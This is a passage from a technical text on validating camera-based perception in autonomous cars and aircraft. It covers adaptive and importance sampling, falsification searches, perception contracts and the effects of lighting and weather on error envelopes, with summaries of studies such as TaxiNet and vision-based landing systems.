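- Boundary refinement picks the point where f(x)·(1 − f(x)) + 0.1·σ(x), again weighted by p(x), is greatest. The first term peaks where the predicted failure probability is one half.
- Failure sampling draws a point at random from the predicted failure region, favouring approaches that are likely in service.

The first two rules gradually reduce the weight on p(x), so the search moves from likely approaches to unlikely ones. For an error envelope, engineers could define a failure as an estimate outside the envelope. But if they know the size of the error, a yes-or-no label wastes information because it does not distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

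After 333 rounds, or 999 images, Moss and colleagues had found 571 failures. They estimated that the detector would miss the runway in 0.58% of approaches in service, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 images. Drawing 999 approaches from the operational model would have produced only about six failures. They note that the estimate depends heavily on the operational model, which they chose by hand and could improve with flight data.

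They could not check the 0.58% against a true value, but they tested the method on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. With 999 measurements each, its estimates were off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the true probability. Uniform random samples fitted with the same process gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. On the third problem, a regular grid did almost as well as the adaptive method, with an error of 0.3%.

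They also tried the rules separately on a problem with two unconnected failure regions, using 90 measurements each time. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94%, because without exploration it can keep refining one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone was off by 4.4%, and all three rules together by 3.6%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from exploration. The other two rules mainly helped find more failures, raising the share of measurements that were failures from 4% to 30%.

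### Cells that close too early

Adaptive sampling takes few samples where the predicted margin is large, so a wrong prediction can lead to larger errors than it would on a uniform grid. Suppose L in the one-dimensional example is really 4 instead of 2. The error in the wide inner cells could then reach 0.02 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.42 metres, nearly twice the budget. On the uniform grid, the extra samples that looked wasteful would limit the error to 0.12 metres, which is still within the inner budget.

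A Gaussian process can fail in the same way if its kernel correlates distant states too strongly. In this example, the correlation falls as exp(−distance/ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale. The process starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and one measurement shows an error of 0.05 metres. The table gives the prediction for a state 0.1 units from the measured one.

| Length scale ℓ | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 3 standard deviations |
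|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.030 m | 0.080 m | 0.27 m |
| 2 | 0.048 m | 0.031 m | 0.14 m |

With a budget of 0.22 metres, the same measurement is enough to classify the state as acceptable with the longer length scale but not with the shorter one. A surprising measurement would not widen the intervals, because σ depends only on the kernel and the sample positions. Engineers have to re-estimate the kernel as data arrive, and even then they can only learn about variation that appears in the samples.

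Narrow spikes in the error are the hardest to find. The uniform grid has samples 0.05 units apart, so at least one always lands inside a spike 0.06 units wide. In the inner part of the adaptive grid, the samples are 0.2 units apart, so a spike of that width at a random position there has a 70% chance of being missed. After a miss, the algorithm closes the cell and never samples it again.

One precaution is to reserve some samples for random exploration. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) does this when searching for starting states from which a controller fails. With a fixed probability, the algorithm draws the next point uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows the straddle rule. If 200 of 1,000 samples are random, the chance that all 200 miss a failure region is 13% for a region with 1% of the volume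 and 82% for one with 0.1%.

### Why adaptive samples cannot give a percentage directly

The runway detector failed on about 57% of its test images, but its estimated failure rate in service was 0.58%, roughly a hundred times lower. The images came from a search that targeted failures, so the 57% is a poor guide to how often failures occur. Hoeffding's inequality, the binomial formula and conformal prediction are not valid for such data, because the choice of each point depends on earlier results. A Lipschitz bound is still valid, because its inequality holds for any set of points.

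Moss and colleagues calculated the 0.58% from the fitted process instead of the raw count. They evaluated its predictions at 250,000 grid points and weighted each by the operational model. This removes the bias in the sample, but the estimate is only as accurate as the fit. It would omit any failure region that the search missed, and it has no confidence bound.

The simplest remedy is to fit the envelope to the adaptive samples and then test it on fresh random draws, as in the previous section. The adaptive samples do not count towards the 688 clean draws that a 99% claim needs at 99.9% confidence, but they improve the envelope, which makes it more likely to pass the test.

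The other remedy is to reweight the samples, which is called *importance sampling*. If engineers draw states near the lane edge ten times as often as the sampling distribution would, each violation there counts as a tenth of a violation. They must know the probability of drawing each point, and every state where a violation is possible must have some chance of being drawn. A point chosen because it has the highest score has no usable probability, so Moss and colleagues offer a version of their first two rules that draws points at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be drawn. The weighted failure rate is guaranteed to equal the true rate only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

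Dietrich and colleagues obtain a guarantee for a finite number of samples by separating the search from the test. They first use a Gaussian process to learn a region F that should contain most of the failures. They then discard the search results and take N independent draws, a share α from F and the rest from the original distribution. No draw can have a weight above W = 1/(1 − α), because the original distribution always contributes. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

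(weighted failure rate) + √( 2V · ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results.

The experiments used a simulated car that has to brake behind another, and a 12-dimensional quadrotor. For the car, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the binomial formula. The faster rate cannot last if α is fixed, because some variance always remains. With α = 0.5 and β = 10⁻⁶, the 1/√N term would become the larger one at about two million draws, even if F matched the failures exactly.

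The gain for the quadrotor was small. With a million draws, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The learned region F missed some failures, which made the method less efficient. The bound was still valid because draws from the original distribution could reach the failures outside F.

Reweighting helps most when violations are rare but do occur, and when engineers can make many draws. If they expect no violations, a plain random test can support the same 99% claim with 688 violation-free draws, compared with about 3,550 for the weighted formula with α = 0.5.

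## Searching for failures to find large perception errors

Engineers use adaptive sampling to learn the perception error across a whole region. *Falsification* is a directed search for a single state and set of conditions in which a stated requirement fails. One failure, however engineers find it, disproves a claim that the requirement holds in every state. It may also reveal a large perception error that earlier samples missed.

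### Giving the requirement a margin

If a simulation reports only "safe" or "unsafe", a car that stays 1.5 metres inside the limit looks the same as one that stays 0.01 metres inside. Falsification tools therefore give each run a *safety margin* (the technical term is robustness), which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For the car that must stay within 2.0 metres of the lane centre,

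margin = min over t of { 2.0 − |y(t)| }.

A run with a greatest offset of 1.4 metres has a margin of 0.6, and one that reaches 2.3 metres has a margin of −0.3. This makes finding a failure an optimisation problem. The software picks a starting state and conditions, simulates a run, and uses the margins from earlier runs to choose the next one. It repeats this until a margin falls below zero or the budget runs out.

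Tools such as Breach derive the margin from a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the margins for A and B, the margin for "always" is the smallest over time, and the margin for "eventually" is the largest. For example, if an aircraft must be within 1.5 metres of a centreline at all times after the first ten seconds, its margin is 1.5 metres minus its greatest deviation in that period.

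When a requirement has parts measured in different units, a margin of 1 metre counts the same as a margin of 1 metre per second, although one may be close to a violation and the other far from one. Dividing each margin by its permitted limit puts them on a common scale.

### Large errors and harmful errors

A search for the largest perception error can find different states from a search for the lowest safety margin. Suppose LaneNet's offset estimate is wrong by a constant 0.5 metres when the car is in mid-lane. The controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, so the car settles 0.5 metres from the centre, with 1.5 metres to spare. Now suppose the car is 1.8 metres from the centre and drifting outwards, and that with exact estimates it would turn back at 1.95 metres. If LaneNet's estimate is 0.2 metres too close to the centre, the controller steers less sharply, and the car may cross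 the limit before it turns back.

A search for large errors would pick the harmless 0.5 metres over the dangerous 0.2. We can correct this by searching for the lowest value of

(error budget at x) − err(x, e),

where the error budget is again the largest error the safety proof allows at that state. With budgets of 0.6 metres in mid-lane and 0.1 metres near the edge, the two errors score 0.1 and −0.1, so the search now prefers the dangerous one.

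This score also takes little compute, because each trial needs only one image. A simulated landing needs about 1,000 images, so engineers could test about 1,000 separate states with the same number of images. But testing single images can turn up errors at states the vehicle never reaches, and it doesn't suit a module that relies on earlier images. A search over whole runs avoids both problems, but some of the failures it finds may have nothing to do with perception.

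### Perfect and worst-case perception

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, combined the two kinds of search. Their example was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured the distance over the last 30 metres. Beyond that, the car depended on a neural network to recognise the vehicle in a camera image. The method has five steps:

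1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier, and record which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
2. Repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. These form the *region of uncertainty*, where the outcome depends on perception.
4. Search for misclassified images, but only at distances within that region.
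5. Simulate the car with the real classifier on those images, to see which mistakes cause a collision.

For step 4, they placed a picture of a car on a desert road and varied its lateral position, its distance and the brightness of the image. They tested two networks on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results. The interpolated maps differed from one network's output on 9% of further test images and from the other's on 17%, so the maps are accurate enough to guide a search but not to replace the networks.

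One of the networks, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, such a miss led to a collision, with a margin of −24.60. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the car avoided the collision despite a misclassification, with a margin of 9.93. In another collision case, AlexNet recognised the vehicle after it was moved sideways, and the margin rose from −23.86 to 9.09. The second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which had no effect because the radar was already in control.

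The method saves the most work when something limits the damage bad perception can do, as the radar does here. A lane-keeping car that steers only by camera has no such backup. If its estimates could be wrong by any amount for a whole run, it could leave the lane from almost any starting state, and nearly the whole state space would be uncertain. Designers would need to assume a smaller worst-case error, such as 0.5 metres.

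They would also have to work out which errors are worst. For emergency braking, never detecting the obstacle is an obvious candidate. A steering estimate can be wrong in either direction and by different amounts at each step, so no single faulty module represents the worst case. The reachability calculation in a perception contract handles this by considering every sequence of errors within the envelope.

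### How much error a landing tolerates

Engineers can also use falsification to estimate the error budget. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) studied the last 800 metres of a simulated light aircraft's approach. They first replaced the camera estimates with true values, added noise to one variable at a time and increased it until Breach found a violation. The aircraft tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres in lateral position and 2.5 degrees in yaw. The camera system's average errors were far smaller, at 0.28 metres and 0.04 degrees.

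Altitude errors came closer to their tolerance, which was 16% of the height above the touchdown point. At the end of the final approach, 5 metres up, that is only 0.8 metres. The average camera error over the whole approach was 0.69 metres, although it may have been smaller near the ground. Taking the altitude from a barometer reduced the average error to 0.03 metres.

These tolerances are weak evidence because Breach had only five attempts at each noise level. Even if the five had been random draws, finding no violation would have ruled out only failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence. Varying one variable at a time also provides little evidence about what happens when several estimates are wrong together. Li and colleagues add that the study did not consider variations in the environment.

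Shoouri and colleagues then started the aircraft from a 21 × 21 grid of deviations from the approach path, up to 10 metres in each direction. With true values, it met the requirements from −6 to 7 metres laterally and from −9 to 8 metres vertically. With the camera, these ranges shrank to −4 to 6 metres laterally and −7 to 6 metres vertically, covering about 40% less area. Successes and failures also became mixed together near the boundary, so a search that assumes a smooth margin could easily go wrong there. Some failures occurred when the aircraft oscillated so severely that the runway left the camera's view.

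### A taxiing aircraft that loses the centreline

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. The Berkeley researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests and records the margin by which each passes or fails. Boeing did not at first tell them which images it had used for training, so they began the search with no hints about where to look.

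They varied six parameters: the aircraft's position along the runway, its distance from the centreline (up to 8 metres), its heading (up to 30 degrees off), the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The requirement was again to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. Each run lasted 30 seconds.

TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The study calls this falsification, but the runs were drawn at random, so the percentages are valid estimates for the chosen sampling distribution, accurate to about two points at 95% confidence. Failures were common enough to find without an optimiser.

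The recorded margins helped to explain the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where another runway crossed the test runway and obscured its markings. Surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon, and when they turned shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. They also reran the failed runs using true positions instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the controller.

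They retrained the network in several ways:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New random set | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set from a Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with extra images near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering the parameters broadly. The extra images near the crossing improved the network there but made it worse on much of the rest of the runway. Adding failure images to an existing training set did not help either. After further training with 20% more images, the network met the requirement in 85% of runs if the new images were random, 82% if they came from a search for failures, and 73% if they all showed the crossing. Retraining also changes the perception error everywhere, so engineers would have to measure it again before fitting an envelope.

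The search for failures used the *cross-entropy method*, which draws a batch of tests from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest margins, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. After about 1,200 runs on the network retrained with random images, 79% of the distribution's probability lay between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, close to the crossing.

### Rare failures and generated errors

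Searches are most useful when failures are too rare for random sampling. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested several search methods on a simulated lunar lander with noise in its observed position and orientation. Collecting about 1,000 failures by random sampling took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. Each search method had 100,000 simulations. With that many, random sampling would have had only about a 5% chance of finding even one failure.

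Their method trains a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of observation errors:

1. Draw error sequences from the assumed noise distribution, and simulate each one.
2. Train the model on the sequences and their safety margins, so that it can generate new sequences for a requested margin.
3. Request margins between the current threshold and failure, then simulate the results.
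4. Lower the threshold to a chosen percentile of the new margins, retrain on all the sequences below the previous threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

They compared it with a cross-entropy search and with *adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to choose a disturbance at each time step. The table shows how many of the sequences generated after training caused a failure, and the *coverage*, which is the share of known failures that had a generated sequence close by. The second system is an autopilot that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground.

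| Method | Lander: failures | Lander: coverage | F-16: failures | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.00006% | – | 0.011% | – |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

Adaptive stress testing produced the most lander failures, but they were nearly all alike. One failure is enough to disprove a safety claim, whereas learning an error envelope requires varied failures, because 900 versions of the same failure reveal a gap in only one place.

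In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a car crossing an intersection, with a different starting state for each run. In the scenario where collisions were rarest, out of four, random sampling found 1,028 collisions in 707 million simulations. The diffusion model for that scenario converged after about five rounds of 256 simulations each. They chose the noise level to make collisions frequent enough to study, so the collision rates are weak evidence about real cars.

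Neither study used a camera or a perception network. The searches found sequences of errors that would cause a failure, but did not show whether any real module would produce them. For an envelope, such searches can be used to estimate the error budget, but engineers would still have to search real or rendered images for such errors.

The lander results suggest looking for errors that persist in one direction. The lander failed mainly because of a roughly constant offset in its observed position and orientation, which made it drift. If the noise at each step is independent, 200 errors in the same direction are extremely unlikely. But a perception network can easily be wrong in the same way for many frames in a row, and LaneNet's estimates had a consistent bias in parts of the lane. A failure that is one in a million under the assumed noise could therefore be common with a real camera.

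### Adding the failures to an envelope

If a search finds an estimate outside the envelope, the envelope does not hold at every state, and the designers have to widen it. With a regression envelope, they can raise the radius around the new point, but they still have to decide how far the increase should extend. With a Lipschitz envelope, a correct L would have ruled out such an error, so either L was too low or the error is discontinuous, and the designers have to recalculate the bound everywhere.

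Like adaptive samples, points found by searching for failures should not be counted in a conformance percentage. Suppose 950 of 1,000 random draws fall inside an envelope, and a search then finds 200 estimates outside it. Pooling the two sets gives 950 out of 1,200, or 79%, which is too low. If the designers widen the envelope just enough to include the 200 points, the pooled figure becomes 1,150 out of 1,200, or 96%, which is also misleading. The widened envelope needs its own test on fresh random draws.

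Importance sampling can still use the searched points if the search drew them at random with known probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability density of a point under the sampling distribution, and q(x) its density under the search. Each point gets an *importance weight*,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated violation rate is

(1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · v(xᵢ),

where v is 1 if the estimate falls outside the envelope and 0 if it does not.

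Suppose the sampling distribution puts 5% of draws near the lane edge, and a search raises this to 50%. A point near the edge has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and any other point has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Out of 1,000 draws, 100 near the edge and 5 elsewhere fall outside the envelope. The unweighted violation rate is 10.5%, but the weighted rate is (100 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9) / 1,000, or 1.95%. Nearly half of the weighted rate comes from the five violations away from the edge, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably.

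The problem is worse when a search concentrates heavily on one area. The distribution that VerifAI learned for the taxiing aircraft put only about 1% of its probability on stretches that make up 70% of the runway. Based on position alone, a failure there would have a weight of about 70. In 1,200 draws, a single such failure would raise the estimated failure rate by nearly six percentage points. Dietrich and colleagues' precaution of taking a fixed share of draws from the original distribution would prevent this.

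Long sequences of errors also produce extreme weights, because the weight of a sequence with independent noise is the product of the weights at each step. If a search makes the chosen error twice as likely at each of 24 steps, the weight of the whole sequence is 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million.

### When a search finds nothing

On the lunar lander, the cross-entropy search learned from 100,000 simulations, but none of the sequences it generated afterwards caused a failure. Random sampling had already found failures, and the diffusion model found them with the same number of simulations. Without those results, engineers might have concluded from the unsuccessful search that the lander was safe.

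An optimiser can settle on one area and never try another, as boundary refinement can without exploration. It can also miss a failure if the margin stays large in nearby runs. For example, if a detector works well until a particular shadow crosses the image, nearby runs look safe and nothing guides the search towards the shadow. The outcome can also depend on the random numbers used in training. Over five training runs on the F-16, adaptive stress testing found failures at an average rate of 41%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so it must have worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

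How the points were chosen determines what a clean result proves. With 688 random draws, designers can make the 99% claim described earlier. With about as many points on a 26 × 26 grid, they can bound the error everywhere by adding a buffer of about 0.019 × L. If an optimiser picked the points, they can make neither claim. Dreossi and colleagues say that this kind of search cannot be expected to prove a system correct. They suggest that their method could support a proof if a verifier established safety in the simplified models and a systematic procedure covered the whole region of uncertainty. Mitra and colleagues class the guarantee from VerifAI as statistical, which fits its use of random sampling.

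Engineers can test the search by planting errors. They could make the simulated module's estimate wrong by 1 metre in a small, randomly chosen part of the state space, check whether the search finds the error, and repeat this with other parts. If the search misses most of the planted errors, its failure to find real ones is very weak evidence that there are none. If it finds nearly all the planted errors but no real ones, that is some evidence against real errors of a similar size and shape, but not against narrower ones.

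## Lighting and weather as sampled parameters

The perception error at a single state varies with the light and weather, which the safety proof does not model. If all the samples come from one overcast afternoon, even a thorough search will miss the errors that low sun causes. An envelope fitted to those samples may be narrow and contain all of them, but fail to contain the errors that occur the next morning.

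### One state, several errors

In an invented example, LaneNet's offset error when the car is 1 metre right of centre is 0.05 metres under cloud, 0.10 metres at clear noon, 0.20 metres at dawn with the sun behind the car, and 0.60 metres with a low sun ahead. Engineers who sample only on one cloudy afternoon would set the envelope's radius to 0.05 metres. Sampling a thousand more positions that afternoon wouldn't correct the radius, because they would still have only one sample of the weather.

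In real test drives, lighting and weather can also be correlated with the state. Suppose a test car drives east at sunrise, facing the sun, and returns west an hour later with the sun behind it. The fitted envelope would be wide for eastbound headings and narrow for westbound ones. It would then be too narrow for a car driving west at sunset, when the low sun is ahead. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this by sampling the state and the conditions independently for every image.

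### Four ways to treat a condition

Engineers can hold a lighting or weather condition fixed, take the worst case over a range of conditions, average over a distribution of them, or restrict the operating domain. The table shows each treatment applied to the example, assuming the proof holds for errors up to 0.3 metres and 2% of drives have a low sun ahead.

| Treatment | Radius | Does the proof succeed? | Claim at this state |
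|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed (cloud) | 0.05 m | Yes | The envelope holds under cloud |
| Worst case over all four conditions | 0.60 m | No | The envelope holds in all four, but is too wide to use |
| Average over drives | 0.20 m | Yes | The envelope holds on 98% of drives |
| Restrict to the first three conditions | 0.20 m | Yes | The envelope holds unless a low sun is ahead |

Averaging and restricting give the same radius here, but under the averaged claim the car still drives into low sun, where its estimate falls outside the envelope every time. The restricted claim requires the car not to rely on its camera in low sun, so something on board has to recognise the condition. The car can predict the sun's position using a clock, a map and a compass. Thin fog is harder to recognise, and a simulator limit such as "fog level 0.3" is of no use until someone matches it to a quantity a sensor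 can measure.

Holding a condition fixed is mainly useful for diagnosis, because any remaining variation in the error must come from the state or from another condition. Results obtained under fixed weather do not extend to other weather.

An envelope built for the worst case across conditions supports the strongest claim. It covers light that changes during a drive, because the proof holds wherever the estimate falls within the envelope at each step. To establish the worst case over a continuous range of conditions, engineers must add the condition as an axis of the sampling grid, which multiplies the number of samples. One bad condition can also widen the envelope until the proof fails, as low sun does here.

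Averaging over lighting and weather avoids adding an axis for them, but engineers must then know how often each condition will occur in service. On a real road, each day counts as roughly one sample of the weather. To claim with 95% confidence that the envelope holds throughout at least 95% of days, they need 59 randomly chosen days without a violation, however many images they take each day.

### The safe region of a landing system

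In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues narrowed the range of lighting for their simulated aircraft until the safety proof succeeded, and measured conformance as an average over the remaining lighting conditions.

The experiments varied ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale. They also varied the angle to the runway of a spotlight representing the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). Normal conditions were an ambient level of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. The perception module uses a neural network to find known points on the runway, then calculates the aircraft's position from them, so it fails when the light hides those points.

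After each failed proof, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes the conditions with large perception errors and refits the envelope. If the reachable set lies completely outside the permitted approach corridor at some moment, the algorithm stops and reports those starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

Starting from a small box of positions, the algorithm succeeded after 12 rounds of narrowing. The range that remained had an irregular shape:

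| Ambient light | Sun angle (radians) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Much of the range | The algorithm removed many conditions |
| Above 1.15 | Much of the range | The algorithm removed many conditions |
| 0.95 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 | The module performed badly because glare hid the runway points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.4 | The module stayed reliable because the sun made up for the dim ambient light |

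The glare was a surprise because the ambient light there was close to normal. An engineer who kept the ambient light at 1.0 and tested only the two extreme sun angles would miss it, because it occurs in the middle of the angle range. An engineer who tested only the four corners of the full range might conclude that the module hardly ever works, because every corner has an ambient level of 0.2 or 1.2, where it often fails.

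Varying one factor at a time gives results that depend on the starting point. From normal conditions, a sweep of the sun angle passes through the glare region, and a sweep of the ambient light shows that the module has trouble below 0.6. Combining the two results would be safe, but it would rule out dim light with the sun at 0.3 radians, where the module works. From an ambient level of 0.8, however, the sweep of the sun angle would miss the glare region. The engineer might then accept every sun angle at every ambient level between 0.6 and 1.15, including the glare region.

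Engineers have to vary ambient level and sun angle together to find the glare region reliably. The region is 0.15 wide on each axis and covers about 3% of the full range. A 35-condition grid, with seven ambient levels and five sun angles, is fine enough to guarantee at least one condition inside it. If the 35 conditions are random instead, the chance that all of them miss is 32%. Li and colleagues drew new conditions for every image, so about 1,300 of 40,000 uniform draws over the full range would have landed in the region.

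The overall conformance percentage could still have hidden the problem. The target was 90%, and failing on every image in the glare would lower an envelope's conformance by only about three percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated conformance separately for each small block of conditions in the remaining range, which reveals blocks with low conformance.

### Flights inside and outside the region

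To check the result, Li and colleagues simulated landings under random conditions inside and outside the region. All 30 landings inside it met the safety requirement, while 8 of the 10 outside it did not. Even with only 10 landings outside the region, the failure rate there is at least 49%, with 95% confidence.

The two safe landings outside the region are also consistent with how the algorithm works, because it removes conditions with large perception errors whether or not those errors are harmful. Safety in the removed conditions is therefore unproven, but some of them may be usable.

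The safe range of lighting also depends on where the aircraft starts. In the successful case, it started 118 to 122 metres up. When Li and colleagues widened this to between 100 and 140 metres, along with a wider range of distances from the runway, the algorithm found a counterexample after splitting the starting states five times and narrowing the conditions eight times. All 30 simulated landings from those states and conditions violated the requirement. The narrowing always keeps the normal conditions in the range, so the counterexample includes normal light, and better weather would not have fixed the problem. An operating domain that lists only weather limits would omit this dependence on the starting state.

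Li and colleagues repeated the study with their racing drone. They rendered its camera images with a neural radiance field, a model that learns a scene from photographs and can draw it from new viewpoints. Fog ranged from 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy), and ambient light from −1 (dark) to 0 (bright). After 23 rounds of narrowing, the safe region was roughly a ball around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulated flights inside that region were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

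In a region like the drone's, conditions closer to normal are generally safer, so an engineer could describe the region with a simple limit on fog and darkness. The aircraft's region can't be described that way, and nobody could have known before sampling which shape to expect.

### Lyapunov perception contracts

The corridor proof follows the aircraft from a particular set of starting states. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for conditions in which the aircraft always returns to its planned path. The method uses a *Lyapunov function*, V, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. If V keeps falling whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, the aircraft must end up in that region.

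For the landing system,

V = ½ · (position error)² + 5 · Σ (1 − cos(angle error)),

where the sum runs over roll, pitch and yaw. The target was to be within 3.6 metres of the planned path, a limit they took from the US Federal Aviation Administration. With no angle error, this corresponds to V = ½ × 3.6², or 6.48, so they defined the target region as all states with V at or below 6.48. Outside it, V had to fall at a rate of at least 0.001.

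To see how much perception error this allows, consider a simplified aircraft that has only a sideways offset, which the controller reduces at a rate proportional to the estimated offset. V then falls whenever the estimate is on the correct side of the path. At 10 metres from the path, the estimate could be wrong by almost 10 metres, and at 3.6 metres by almost 3.6. Inside the target region, V does not have to fall. This avoids the problem in Hsieh and colleagues' proof, which allowed almost no error in mid-lane. The real aircraft has six coupled state variables, so its allowable error is harder to calculate.

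The algorithm has the same structure as the earlier one, but a different test:

1. Fit an envelope over the current range of conditions.
2. Divide the states into a fine grid, and use a tool called CROWN to calculate an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell.
3. If V falls in every cell outside the target region, stop and return the range of conditions as the operating domain.
4. Otherwise, shrink the range towards the normal conditions, draw new samples and repeat.

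Li and colleagues ran it on two sets of images. The first came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as before. The second came from Google Earth scenery of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1.0 and snow from 0 to 0.4. Normal conditions for the second set were unchanged light and no snow. The module estimated only the aircraft's position, because onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measured its orientation.

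The algorithm found an operating domain for each set of images. The domains are *non-convex*, which means that a straight line between two safe conditions can pass through unsafe ones. For example, an aircraft might land safely with the sun at one angle in the morning and another in the afternoon, but not at an angle in between, and testing only those two angles would not reveal this.

The paper's theorem is stronger than the sampling supports. It states that the algorithm returns a Lyapunov perception contract, which by definition must contain the module's estimate at every state and in every condition of the domain. But the envelope comes from the same fitting procedure as LearnContract, which is meant to cover only a chosen share of random draws.

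The domains also depend on how realistic the images are. Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, studied a small tilt-rotor aircraft that lands vertically. They consider Gazebo's images too unrealistic for testing perception, so they used Gazebo only to simulate the aircraft's motion and took the camera images from CARLA, a photorealistic driving simulator, in an environment with adjustable weather and wind. They still expect some gap between simulated and real performance. Google Earth scenery has a different weakness, because its aerial photographs contain the shadows of a particular day, and dimming the picture doesn't remove them.

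A safe region from one simulator may therefore have a different shape outdoors. Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure this difference. According to TEA Lab's *New preprint unified VV for vision systems*, their method first proves a safety guarantee for a model of the system that includes its uncertainty, then quantifies how far that guarantee applies to the real world.

### Cruise control in fog and rain

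Some vehicles have to keep driving when the weather gets worse, so restricting the domain may not be practical. The correction method of Miao and colleagues instead controls the car as if it were in the riskiest state consistent with its estimate. Their simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, using one network to detect that vehicle and LaneNet to detect the lane.

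The experiments covered six kinds of weather on three roads with three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. Weather 1 to Weather 5 had decreasing amounts of fog and rain, and the sixth kind was clear. When the car received the true values from the simulator, all 54 scenarios were safe. With the real perception module, all 45 scenarios in fog and rain were unsafe and all 9 in clear weather were safe, so sampling only in clear weather would have missed every failure.

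A separate network infers the set of states the car might really be in. Miao and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 samples from 20 kinds of weather and the same three roads, or roughly 83 samples for each combination of weather and road. The network learned to infer the weather along with the state, but they dropped the weather when they built the set, so the car did not need to know what the weather was.

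The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. The table breaks this down by weather and controller, and each entry covers three roads.

| Weather | Pure pursuit | Stanley | Kinematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most fog and rain) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 (least fog and rain) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

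Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 scenarios to gaps in conformance, as the true state was sometimes missing from the inferred set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so some gaps were to be expected.

Weather alone does not explain where the gaps caused trouble, since the correction worked better in Weather 2 than in the milder Weathers 3 and 4. The controller made a bigger difference. The kinematic controller was safe in all 15 scenarios, while pure pursuit was safe in only 6, even though the same network inferred the states for all three controllers. The controllers may have taken the car to different states, some of which were rare in the training data, which came from runs with a safe controller. If so, sampling more kinds of weather would not be enough, and the engineers would also have to sample states away from the normal path in each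 kind.

### Covering combinations of discrete conditions

Rain on a wet road at night may cause an error that rain, a wet road or darkness alone does not. Engineers can list every combination of categorical conditions, but the list quickly becomes too long to test. *Combinatorial coverage* is a compromise. A set of tests has *t-way coverage* if, for every group of t factors, each combination of their values appears in at least one test.

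Take three factors with two values each. There are eight combinations in all, but four tests are enough for two-way coverage:

| Test | Time | Road | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | Noon | Wet | Foggy |
| 3 | Dawn | Dry | Foggy |
| 4 | Dawn | Wet | Clear |

Any two columns together contain all four pairs of values. For example, the time and road columns contain noon with dry, noon with wet, dawn with dry and dawn with wet. Each test covers three pairs, so the four tests cover all 12 pairs exactly once.

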